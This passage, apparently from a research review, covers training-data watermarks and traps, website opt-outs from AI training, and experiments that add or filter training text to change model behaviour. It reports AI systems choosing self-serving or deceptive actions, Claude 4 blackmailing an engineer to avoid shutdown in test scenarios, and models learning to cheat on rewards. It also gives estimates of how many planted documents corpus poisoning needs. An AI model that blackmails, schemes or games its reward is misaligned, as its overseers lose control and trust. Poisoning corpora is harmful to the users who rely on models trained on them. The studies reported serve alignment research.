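Bouaziz and colleagues also trained a 360-million-parameter model on 5, 10 and 20 billion tokens, cutting the marked share in proportion as the corpus grew. The match rates were 25%, 25% and 20%. They conclude that the number of marked tokens matters rather than their share, and put the "critical mass" at about 120,000. Their published percentages work out at 150,000 marked tokens in all three runs, so the runs support the claim that the number needed stays nearly constant as the corpus grows, but they don't show the minimum. Another of their tests,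 with the same model size and marked share, had a match rate of 80%, so results can vary a lot between secrets.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) report the opposite pattern for memorised text. They inserted passages up to 256 times into corpora of 100 and 500 billion tokens and trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. For the same number of copies, the models memorised a passage less well when the corpus was larger. Models could also forget text that appeared only early in training.

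The studies may disagree partly because their models had different amounts of text for their size. The marks survived in the 360-million-parameter model at up to 56 tokens per parameter and in Wei, Wang and Jia's 410-million-parameter model at up to 29. They faded in the 70-million-parameter model, which reached 171 tokens per parameter, and the smaller *Hubble* model went from 100 to 500. But the larger *Hubble* model had only about 13 to 63, so this can't be the whole explanation if dilution affected it as well. Memorising a passage also differs from learning a response that researchers have optimised a model's training data to teach. An owner facing a modern developer is safer assuming that a bigger corpus will weaken the mark.

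### When the developer deletes repeats

Developers often remove duplicate text before training, which is a problem for any mark that depends on exact copies. Meeus and colleagues point out that most of this filtering compares whole documents, so a mark repeated inside different documents would remain. A filter that compares shorter passages would delete nearly all the copies, but running one over terabytes of text takes a lot of computation.

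The *Winter Soldier* marks only partly avoid the problem. In the set-up described, each secret had 64 texts of 256 tokens, so reaching 150,000 tokens meant using each text about nine times. A standard quality filter also classed every text as low quality.

Other marks avoid exact repetition. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes "fuzzy" traps, which are near-copies of one original. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses varied, plausible passages about an invented entity. Models remembered the entity better when there were more passages, when the passages were longer, and when they included a wider range of invented details.

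### Access and the small website

Companies that sell access to a model often reveal only its written answers, which can keep the owner from measuring even a strong trace.

| Test | What the owner needs from the model |
|---|---|
| Random strings and copyright traps | The probability of every token in a text the owner supplies |
| Watermarked text, sensitive version (Sander and colleagues; Kirchenbauer and colleagues) | The model's prediction after every token of a supplied text |
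| Watermarked text, less sensitive version (Sander and colleagues) | Written answers to roughly 10,000 queries |
| Optimised marks (Bouaziz and colleagues) | The 20 most likely tokens at each step |

Recent work has improved the tests that use only a model's written answers, at least for fine-tuning. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) made randomly chosen pairs of words appear together more often, and detected this mark with p-values below 1% when less than 5% of the fine-tuning tokens carried it. In *Leave No TRACE* (2025), a watermark remained detectable after further training on 2.94 million clean examples, although the p-value rose from about 10⁻⁹⁴ to 10⁻³⁶.

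A small website could plausibly reach the BLOOM dose by putting one string on 90 pages, if the developer kept every page. In Graf and colleagues' test of the Olmo filters, only 7.2% of ordinary pages with comments survived. At that rate, the site would need about 1,250 pages. Traps look less practical for a small site. A site with 100 pages could put all 36 traps from the earlier calculation on every page, but this would add 3,600 tokens to pages that typically have about 1,400.

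Optimised marks need fewer copies but more expertise. In an earlier version of *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that the owner must train a language model before making the marks. It is easier to have a model reword documents so that they carry a watermark, as *STAMP Your Content* (2025) does in case studies of paper abstracts and blog posts. Most of the authors surveyed found the new wording acceptable, though rephrasing can introduce errors.

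Owners have to add all these marks before publication, so the marks can't protect pages that crawlers have already copied. Small sites could increase the number of marked copies by sharing one mark, but a positive result would then show that the developer had used some of the sites, but not which ones.

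## How many sites opt out of AI training, and what does their absence change?

Marking text may help an owner prove that a developer used it, but many owners would rather keep their text out of the corpus. In an October 2026 count of 3.4 million sites in five European countries, about 1.3% had published statements refusing AI training. Many respected news publishers also refuse it. Yet when researchers removed every page from sites that had opted out, a small model's general knowledge barely changed.

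### How a site opts out

A robots.txt file specifies which parts of a site each crawler should not fetch, so an owner can refuse GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, and still admit search engines. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) lists the weaknesses of this format, which dates from 1994. The file relies on crawlers to obey it, and it gives the owner no way to check that a visitor calling itself GPTBot really is GPTBot. The rules also can't separate a crawler's purposes. If a company uses one crawler for both search and training, an owner who refuses it also disappears from the company's search results.

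Content Signals address the last problem. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, introduced them in 2025. A site's owner adds a line to robots.txt such as "Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no", which allows indexing but refuses training. Crawlers can still ignore the line, because nothing in the technology enforces it.

European Union law gives such statements some force. A 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including commercial AI developers, copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (analysing them by computer) unless the rightholder has expressly reserved that use. For online content, the directive gives "machine-readable means" as an example of an appropriate way to reserve it. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations.

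It is less clear which opt-out statements count. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) reports that an Amsterdam court found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers, while a Budapest appeal court accepted robots.txt as a valid objection in a case about a search engine. The European Commission consulted on a list of accepted formats in December 2025 but had not published one by October 2026.

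### How many sites do it

An early large audit, by Longpre and colleagues in 2024, covered 14,000 domains behind three training corpora. According to Chowdhury, restrictions on AI crawlers were almost non-existent in April 2023 but covered more than 5% of the corpora's tokens a year later. Lawenda reports that the audit found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most tokens, compared with 3.4% of a random sample.

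In October 2026, Lawenda visited every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists taken from the Common Crawl archive. Of the 3,445,751 sites that responded, 45,837 opted out. The opt-out rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. A site counted as opting out only if it refused AI use specifically, for example by closing the whole site to a named AI crawler or by publishing a Content Signal against training.

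Popular sites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as other sites, depending on the country. Among the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000, the opt-out rate was 31.3%. An accurate survey of well-known sites can therefore report a rate many times higher than an accurate survey of a whole national web.

Common Crawl's lists also miss many of the sites that opt out. Its crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt, so a site that blocks CCBot rarely enters the archive or any list made from it. Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the official register of Slovak domains. Of the 7,787 that responded, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list, so the list missed about a third of the opt-outs. Sites that blocked CCBot accounted for the difference. Of the five countries, only Slovakia had a public register, so the size of the gap in the others is unknown.

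### Who makes the choice

Many owners don't write their own robots.txt file because the company that hosts their site or shop writes it for them. Lawenda compared the files with the companies' templates to see how often sites used each company's setting.

| Company and setting | How it works | Share of the company's sites that opt out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, Polish online shops | On unless the owner changes it | 95.2% |
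| Shoptet, Czech, Slovak and Hungarian online shops | On unless the owner changes it | 60.3% to 67.0% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Off until the owner switches it on | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace | Off until the owner switches it on | 0.19% |

Shoptet's template accounts for 78% of Czech opt-outs. Without it, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%, assuming that none of the shops using it would otherwise have opted out. Archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops show that the line refusing training appeared on 23 of them between the first half of August and the middle of September 2026. Shoptet's update therefore seems to have more than quadrupled the Czech rate within weeks.

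Opting users out of AI training by default avoids the participation problem in Hardt and colleagues' theory of collective action, where a self-interested person joins a group only if it is already succeeding. With a default, everyone belongs to the group until they leave. It is legally unsettled whether a platform's default counts as the rightholder's own decision.

The percentage of sites that opt out is a poor guide to how much text a corpus loses. Thousands of small shops probably publish mostly product descriptions, while a single newspaper can have decades of articles. The number of tokens removed from a corpus is a better measure. Apertus is a family of open models from Swiss universities whose developers removed all pages from any site that blocked at least one of a list of AI crawlers. *Apertus* (2025) reports that this cut the English web data from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens and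 the multilingual data from 47 to 45 trillion, losses of about 8% and 4%.

### Refusing crawlers at the network

A company that carries a site's traffic can refuse a crawler's request, whether or not the crawler obeys robots.txt. Cloudflare carries traffic for more than 20% of the web, according to Chowdhury. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, reports that 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training. If Cloudflare served a fifth of all websites, those sites would make up 3.4% of the web, more than twice the overall rate in Lawenda's count. The comparison is rough, because Cloudflare's customers are worldwide and its share of the web may not be a share of sites. But the files Lawenda collected don't record these network-level refusals, so the number of sites that refuse training is probably higher than the count suggests.

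Seventeen percent of Cloudflare's sites block training, but at most 2.09% use its managed robots.txt. One possible reason for the gap is that since July 2025 Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether they want to block AI crawlers, and answering a question takes less initiative than finding a setting. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*, reports that domains funded by advertising now disallow training by default, which could raise the 17% further.

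Mixed-use crawlers, which serve several purposes, are harder to refuse. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* reports that in June 2026, 52% of the crawler requests Cloudflare could classify were for training, and over 36% came from mixed-use crawlers. Google's crawler is mixed-use, and few publishers can do without the visitors Google sends them. Chowdhury puts Google's share of the visitors that search engines and similar services send to websites at roughly 88%.

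In July 2026, Cloudflare announced that from September 15 it would block crawlers used for both search and training if a customer refused training, but it changed the plan before then. Rijo explains that site owners can now choose a setting called Disallow AI Training, which blocks the training crawlers of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI but admits those of Google, Apple and Microsoft for search. Cloudflare only asks these three companies not to train on the site, through its robots.txt file. According to Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*, Google and Apple honour such requests, and Microsoft plans to support them from early 2027. Owners who don't trust the companies to comply can choose a stricter setting, but it also removes their sites from search.

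*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) describes tests on the researchers' own servers in which most AI companies' crawlers obeyed robots.txt, but some, including crawlers from Meta, did not. In August 2025, Cloudflare reported that the AI search company Perplexity was using undeclared crawler names and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had refused its declared crawler. Cloudflare sells protection against such crawling, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. Some apparent violations may also come from impostors using a well-known crawler's name.

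### Which sources disappear

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. In May 2025, 60.0% of the reputable sites with a robots.txt file closed the whole site to at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Counting sites without the file as open lowers these figures to about 58% and 7%. In September 2023, the share of reputable sites refusing at least one crawler was 23%.

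The gap between reputable and misinformation sites is narrower for requests refused at the network level than for robots.txt rules. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested home pages under the name ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, about a quarter of the sites in each group refused. Under another Anthropic name, 18.0% of reputable sites and 10.2% of misinformation sites refused. Misinformation sites are therefore less open to crawlers than their robots.txt files suggest.

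Suppose that 90% of the text on some topic comes from reputable sites and 10% from misinformation sites, and that a developer removes every site that refuses at least one AI crawler. Of every 100 documents, 36 reputable ones (90 × 0.40) and about 9 misinformation ones (10 × 0.909) would remain. Misinformation's share would rise from 10% to about 20% (9.1 / 45.1). The next table shows how the result changes if the developer removes only the sites that refuse one particular crawler.

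| Sites that vanish | Reputable documents left | Misinformation documents left | Misinformation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Those that refuse CCBot | 46.5 | 9.7 | 17% |
| Those that refuse GPTBot | 42.7 | 9.5 | 18% |
| Those that refuse any AI crawler | 36 | 9.1 | 20% |

The calculation assumes that sites refusing crawlers publish as much on the topic as other sites of the same kind, that no old copies or reprints of their text survive, and that the developer doesn't filter out poor sources. Under these assumptions, the ratio of misinformation to reputable text rises by a factor of about 2.3 (0.909 / 0.40), whatever the starting mix. A topic that started with 1% misinformation would end up with 2.2%, and one that started with 50% would end up with 69%.

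When sites opt out, the corpus also loses text that could have contradicted a planted claim. As a rough rule, an attacker may need ten planted documents for each one that contradicts them, so 1,000 contradicting documents would require 10,000 planted ones. If 60% of the contradicting documents disappeared, the attacker would need only 4,000. Planting a response to a made-up trigger would not get easier, because no existing text contradicts it.

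### What a model loses

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained models with and without the pages of sites that had opted out by January 2025. They used FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of educational web pages, and applied each site's current robots.txt to all its earlier pages. This removed 8% of the tokens. The mix of topics and page types hardly changed, although the shares of news and of science and technology fell slightly and the share of personal blogs rose.

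The main experiment used models with 1.5 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens. The model trained on everything averaged 42.5% on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and the one trained without the opted-out pages averaged 42.8%. When the researchers also removed the sites of 1,158 news publishers, which held about another 4% of the tokens, the average was 42.6%.

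These averages are weaker evidence than they look. The restricted model's small lead comes entirely from one test, on which it scored 57.5% against the other model's 52.2%. Without that test, it would trail by 0.3 points. On a common-sense test with five possible answers per question, both models scored about 20%, no better than guessing, so that test could not have revealed a loss. Small models trained this briefly may learn too little for the missing pages to matter.

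Both models also processed the same amount of text, so the experiment tests the effect of a different mix of text, not of less text. That is the relevant comparison for a developer with more text than it can train on. A developer that already uses everything it can find would also have less text to train on when sites opt out.

FineWeb-Edu comes from Common Crawl, which respects each site's robots.txt at the time of the crawl. Anything a publisher wrote after blocking Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, should be missing from both versions of the corpus, apart from copies on other sites. The experiment therefore mostly measures the effect of losing pages that Common Crawl collected before their owners objected. Losing newer articles could do more harm, particularly to a model's knowledge of recent events.

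The restricted model did worse on specialised knowledge, specifically on facts from tables and lists and on questions built around deliberately falsified claims. Fan and colleagues think newspaper articles help models resist false claims. If so, losing reputable sources would matter even where general scores stay level.

They also took a model that had trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without opted-out pages and trained it on 100 billion more, adding back opted-out pages from one field at a time. Restoring the medical pages raised the score on a test of biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a test of public health and science from 44.5% to 46.9%. Restoring news or mathematics and science pages made no consistent difference. In a shorter experiment, with 100 billion tokens in all, the medical pages did not clearly help, so a model may need a lot of general training before it benefits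 from them.

A later release shows that developers can build capable models without opted-out pages. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) continued training the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model on 4 trillion more tokens and the 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion more, again respecting opt-outs retroactively. The smaller model leads comparable fully open models on tests of knowledge. The report doesn't compare either model with a copy trained on the withheld pages, so it remains unknown whether the small effect Fan and colleagues found also holds for larger models.

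Losing one exceptional source can affect a model more clearly than losing many ordinary websites. *Stacked from One* (2026) reports that language models were worse at predicting text when their further training left out Books3, a large collection of copyrighted books that is no longer available online. The researchers suggest that professionally written books are better organised and contain less noise than most other data.

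### Why withholding takes more than planting

If nothing contradicts a planted signal, an attacker mainly has to supply enough documents. The success of withholding depends on what everyone else leaves in the corpus. If a model can learn something from n examples and N exist, the owners must withhold a share greater than

1 − n/N

to keep the model from learning it. Verma and colleagues' estimate that image generators need 200 to 600 training images to imitate a style makes this concrete.

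| Images in the style | Share to withhold to leave 600 | Share to withhold to leave 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 98% |
| 213,000 (Van Gogh's style) | 99.7% | 99.9% |

An artist who controls all 1,000 pictures in a personal style could withhold enough of them to change a model's behaviour, but no single owner or small group could do that with pictures in Van Gogh's style. Nobody has made a similar estimate for facts in text, but the same reasoning may explain why removing news had little effect and removing medical pages had more. Many sites report the same events, while a few large publishers may hold much of the detailed medical text.

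Copies on other sites weaken an opt-out further. Fan and colleagues counted documents that shared a run of 50 words or tokens with a page from the *New York Times* website. These made up 0.354% of the full corpus and 0.267% of the restricted one, so about three-quarters of the overlap remained. Many of the matches they inspected were republished articles, which the owner of the original can't remove by changing its own robots.txt.

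Pages from sites that opt out can also enter training data through earlier crawls. Common Crawl's data goes back to 2008, and a new robots.txt rule does not delete pages from copies that developers already hold. The Apertus developers applied current opt-outs to crawls as far back as 2013, but each developer chooses whether to do this.

Licensing can also put withheld text back into some models' training data. A publisher may refuse crawlers so that it can charge for access. Cloudflare has been testing a system since July 2025 that charges crawler operators for each page, and in July 2026 it began experimenting with payments when a publisher's content appears in an answer. If a developer pays for training access, the text is missing only from its competitors' corpora. Public corpora, which researchers can study, could then lose more text than commercial ones.

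An invented example shows how these leaks add up. Suppose that owners of 60% of the reputable text on a topic opt out, and that crawlers obey for 90% of it. Half of that text is too new to be in earlier crawls, and 75% has no copy elsewhere. If these proportions are independent, the share that actually disappears is

0.60 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 ≈ 20%

If the same leaks apply to misinformation sites, 9.1% of which opt out, misinformation's share of the text on the topic would rise from 10% to about 12%, rather than the 20% calculated earlier. If a developer applied opt-outs to old crawls, it would remove about 40% of the reputable text, twice as much as before, and misinformation's share would rise to about 15%.

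## How much text must a developer add or remove to change how a model behaves?

A developer can remove any text from a corpus and add new text, whereas a website owner can only withhold its own. Developers who work on safety have tried both adding and removing text. In the fullest comparison, adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, equal to about 1% of the training data, cut a model's rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Removing about 9% of the corpus, including most of its text about AI, cut the rate only to 31%.

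### Documents about how AI systems behave

Science fiction and safety research describe many AI systems that lie to their makers or resist shutdown. A model trained on such text might learn that AIs behave this way, and then do the same when a prompt tells it that it is an AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by varying what the training data contained about AI. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data.

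The researchers' test has 4,174 questions, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters on AI safety. Each question describes a dilemma and offers two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The misalignment rate is the percentage of questions on which the model picks the action the researchers class as misaligned. They averaged this rate over eight versions of the prompt, half of which list the actions in reverse order.

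For 2,671 of the questions, language models wrote documents about AI systems in similar situations, in forms such as research papers, news articles and plot summaries. In one set the AI takes the aligned action, and in the other it takes the misaligned one. Each set has about 2,800 documents per question, averaging about 740 tokens each. The other 1,503 questions have no documents, so they show whether the effect carries over to new dilemmas.

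Tice and colleagues used a list of words and names to remove text about AI. They excluded any document that contained a single term such as "OpenAI" or "Skynet", or a combination such as "robot" and "dangerous". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents and 7.9% of the midtraining documents. They replaced these with extra copies of other documents, so the corpus stayed the same size.

The table gives the misalignment rates. The last column shows the rates after post-training on the questions that had documents, without any instruction to be helpful or harmless.

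| What the developer changed | Synthetic tokens | Questions with documents | Questions without documents | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% |
| Removed text about AI | none | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% |
| Added good behaviour throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% |
| Added good behaviour in midtraining | 500 million | 6.0% | 4.3% | 24.2% |
| Added good behaviour at the end | 500 million | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% |
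| Added bad behaviour throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% |
| Added bad behaviour in midtraining | 500 million | 67.2% | 59.8% | 44.6% |
| Added bad behaviour at the end | 500 million | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% |

When the documents were included throughout training, those about good behaviour had six times as much effect as those about bad behaviour. Part of the reason may be how much text on each topic the training data already contained. The filter removed 46.5 billion tokens from the pretraining data, so the 5 billion synthetic tokens added at that stage were roughly 10% of the text about AI (5 / 51.5). The real figure is probably higher, because the filter's word list also caught a lot of unrelated text. Ordinary web text rarely describes an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, so the documents about good behaviour made up a large share of the text on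 that topic. Web text already had many descriptions of scheming AI systems, so documents about them added proportionally less.

Before post-training, combining the two methods gave only slightly better results than adding documents alone. The model with filtered data and documents about good behaviour added throughout had a misalignment rate of 4.2%. After post-training, its rate was 15.6%, a little worse than without the filter.

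### A smaller dose, placed later

Each model that received synthetic documents only late in training got 500 million tokens of them, less than 0.1% of its training data. Before post-training, this changed the misalignment rate more than 5.5 billion synthetic tokens spread over all of training did.

Tice and colleagues ended training with a stage of one billion tokens, half from synthetic documents about AI systems in dilemmas and half from repeated midtraining data. The synthetic documents in this stage were 0.1% of the whole corpus, but they made up half the data in each of its roughly 240 updates. In midtraining, the same number of synthetic tokens made up 1% of the data over about 12,000 updates. So 0.1% of the corpus was enough to change the model's behaviour when it was also half of the final training stage.

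The experiment doesn't show the smallest dose that works, because the researchers tried only one amount at each stage. The smallest dose may be lower than the amount they used. They tested the models every 8.4 billion tokens during midtraining, about 84 million of them synthetic, and the rate usually approached its final value early in the stage. But midtraining was also when the models first practised multiple-choice questions in large numbers, so some of the early change may come from learning the format. The model trained on documents about bad behaviour from the start became less misaligned early in midtraining, even though it continued to receive those documents at the same rate, and there is no good explanation for this.

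Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed quantity of documents would also be enough for larger models. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 500 million would be 0.003%. Keeping the share at 0.09% would take about 13.6 billion tokens, and keeping it at 1% would take 150 billion, or about 200 million documents. Experiments with planted backdoors suggest that teaching a model a simple response to a made-up trigger takes a nearly constant number of documents, regardless of model size. This may not hold for a general tendency, which has to compete with far more existing text than a made-up trigger does.

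### After post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training on about two million example conversations and more than 250,000 pairs of better and worse answers, with no reinforcement learning. The gap between the unchanged model and the one with documents about good behaviour throughout narrowed from about 36 percentage points to 22. With an added instruction to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the two models' rates were 33.5% and 9.3%.

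The ranking of the three placements changed. Documents added in midtraining lost much of their effect, while those added at the end kept almost as much of theirs as those spread throughout. With the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the late dose gave 9.4%, almost the same as the dose eleven times larger. This is useful because developers can try a short final stage on a finished base model without repeating pretraining, which costs about $35,000 even for a model of this size.

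Post-training raised the misalignment rate of the models trained on documents showing good behaviour, slightly where the documents ran throughout training and much more where they came late. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between their documents, which were about deception and power-seeking, and the safety examples in post-training, which were mainly about refusing harmful or toxic requests. The model trained on documents about bad behaviour throughout ended up less misaligned than the unchanged model, at 26.9% against 34.9%. This may be because bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that already represents it clearly. That can't be the full explanation, because the models trained on the same kind of document late in training remained more misaligned than the unchanged one.

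Further fine-tuning on 729 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code did not undo the effect. But fine-tuning on harmful advice made every model broadly misaligned, whatever its pretraining data.

The documents reduced capability slightly, but the size of the drop was hard to measure. Average scores on seven standard tests fell from 49% to 45% when good documents were included throughout training, and to 47% when they were added late. Most of the larger drop came from two tests, easy science questions (85% to 74%) and everyday physical reasoning (66% to 55%). A model trained on the same documents and filtered data did not score lower on either test, but its arithmetic score fell from 35% to 24%. Each condition had only one training run, and such large swings on individual tests suggest that chance plays a large part.

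### What a choice between two options can show

A model that picks at random would have a misalignment rate of 50%. The unchanged base model's rate of 45% is close to that, so it is weak evidence that ordinary web text makes models prone to misbehave. The model may have had no firm preference, and it was more inclined than any other model to favour an option because of its position in the list. The rise to 74% when documents about bad behaviour were added late in training is much stronger evidence that models can learn misconduct from descriptions of it.

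The model could also have learned the right answers to particular dilemmas, because there were so many documents per question. The rate fell just as steeply on questions without documents, which is evidence against this. But a single model wrote all the questions, in the same style and about the same kinds of risk. The trained model might pass by learning to recognise the option that sounds obedient, which would not help much in a long task where no one lists the options.

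The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, which trained on none of these documents, had a rate of 15.2% after its own post-training, about the same as the models with documents added at the end. Its predecessor, Olmo 2, reached 7.7% when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. Both trained on much more text than the models in the experiment. The synthetic documents greatly improved a weak starting point, but it is not yet known how much they would improve a strong one.

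The type of document mattered as well. Tice and colleagues tried 881 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a kind and dependable AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. This worked much less well than the late doses in the table, even though it was more text. They suggest that this may be because novels are mostly plot and scenery, or because a model this small can't generalize from stories about a loyal AI companion to a decision about its own successor.

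### Three million tokens or three hundred million

Stories did work on larger models. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on 14 million tokens of stories about AI systems that follow Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave, significantly reduced such behaviour. The stories were not written to resemble the test.

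These tests are harder than choosing between two options, because the model has to act as an agent and find the misconduct for itself. The next table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after fine-tuning on different kinds of conversation, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added conversations | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
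| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI resists temptation in scenarios like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Same scenarios, with answers that reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last row, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so it has no chance to misbehave. These conversations resemble the test less than any of the others, yet 3 million tokens of them lowered the test score as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader automated audit, where training on the test-like conversations brought little improvement. A model can therefore score low on one test because it has learned that test, without behaving much better elsewhere.

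Token counts are a poor measure of dose when the quality of the text varies this much. In a final step, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution better. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped that step, the rate was 19% instead of 1%, with the same questions and nearly the same amount of text.

The document datasets were larger than the conversation datasets. Training on more than 300 million tokens, mostly discussions of the constitution, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%, and the best mixture of documents and stories reduced it from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, so the effect seems to grow gradually with the amount of text, with no visible threshold. The improvement also persisted through reinforcement learning. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of Claude's corpus, so we can't say what share of the training data any of these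 datasets made up.

Synthetic documents can also teach narrower beliefs and values. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) describe earlier experiments in which models trained on reports that language models often cheat on their reward signal began to cheat more, while models trained on reports of the opposite cheated less. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents taught models facts about the constitution better than conversations did. They suspect that a model is used to learning facts from documents, and may learn from a conversation only that the assistant makes such statements.

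Brazilek and Tidmarsh used about 2,500 documents (some 5 million tokens) to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model more concerned about animals. Most were mock institutional reports in which concern for animal welfare accompanied good results. The trained model scored 77% on a test of 26 open questions, which another model marked. A model trained on a similar number of questions and answers about animals scored 40%, but the comparison is uneven because those answers contained only 190,000 tokens.

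The advantage did not last. After 2,500 examples of ordinary instruction data, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%, and after 5,000 they were practically equal. But Tice and colleagues' models kept most of the effect through millions of examples. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect their effect faded because they added documents to a model that had already been through post-training. They also trained only a small set of added weights, and the doses in the two studies differed a hundredfold. Any of these could explain why one effect lasted longer, and a developer who wants a lasting change has reason to be wary of results from a few thousand documents.

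### Taking knowledge out

Developers mostly remove text for a different purpose, to keep a model from learning how to make biological or chemical weapons. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered such material out of the pretraining data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, the filtered model was about ten times more resistant to fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge than a model with the best safeguards added after training. The filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt.

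*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous, and it removed over 8% of the training data. If those rates held for the whole corpus, hazardous text would make up about 3.6% of it, and the 2% of that text the filter missed would come to some 360 million tokens out of 500 billion. The true amount is probably much smaller, since dangerous biology is rarer than that. Still, the calculation shows how a filter that misses only 2% of hazardous documents can leave behind as much text as some developers add on purpose.

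Another weakness of filtering whole documents is that a harmless document can contain a few relevant sentences. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from occasional French quotations in the English pages it was trained on. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford therefore compared removing documents with removing individual tokens. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

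After document filtering, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth of the compute. With token filtering, the fraction was less than one seven-thousandth. The second figure is probably an extrapolation, because compute rises with the square of model size under the Chinchilla rule, so the largest model used only about 870 times as much compute as the smallest. The filtered models did little better than guessing on medical exam questions, and their performance in other subjects barely fell, apart from a small drop in biology.

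Rathi and Radford found that, after a short course of refusal training, a model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered other questions. This token-filtering result goes against the concern that a model can't refuse dangerous questions it doesn't understand. However, a model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

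### How much can a filter miss?

Shilov and colleagues tested this directly with simple stories in English and Spanish. They trained a 64-million-parameter model that was meant to know only English, and let a chosen percentage of the Spanish text through the filter. Even a small amount of Spanish text sharply improved the model's Spanish, and a filter that caught 99% of it was clearly worse than a perfect one.

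The reason is clearer in token counts. About 720 million of the corpus's 1.2 billion tokens were Spanish, so 1% of the Spanish was about 7 million tokens. That was roughly 1.5% of the corpus left after filtering, a larger share than the synthetic documents had in Tice and colleagues' experiment.

Rathi and Radford saw a similar pattern when they deliberately mislabelled some tokens. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels 11% of the time. Adding a few more errors made the filtering much less effective, and each further increase mattered less. Removing the last few percent of the relevant text therefore has far more effect than removing the first few.

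Filtering more aggressively removes more of the targeted text, but also more harmless text. According to Rathi and Radford, this affects large models less because they can learn other subjects from the remaining text, but aggressive filtering still lowered performance in every case.

Shilov and colleagues propose a method for removing a subject from a model even when a classifier misses some of the text about it. During training, text that the classifier recognises can change only a small, reserved part of the model, which the developer sets to zero afterwards. Unrecognised text on the subject tends to change the same part, since the model already uses it for that subject. In one run, the rest of the model learned only as much from 144 million tokens of unrecognised Spanish as it would from about one million tokens in ordinary training. In a test on Wikipedia, the method used about 5% more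 compute. The largest model they tried had 254 million parameters, so the method's value for a modern model is unproven.

*DETER* (2026) describes a more forceful approach that uses some of the removed text to push the model's weights in the opposite direction. The model still trains normally on any relevant document the filter misses, and learns from it what the developer wanted to suppress.

### Putting the knowledge back

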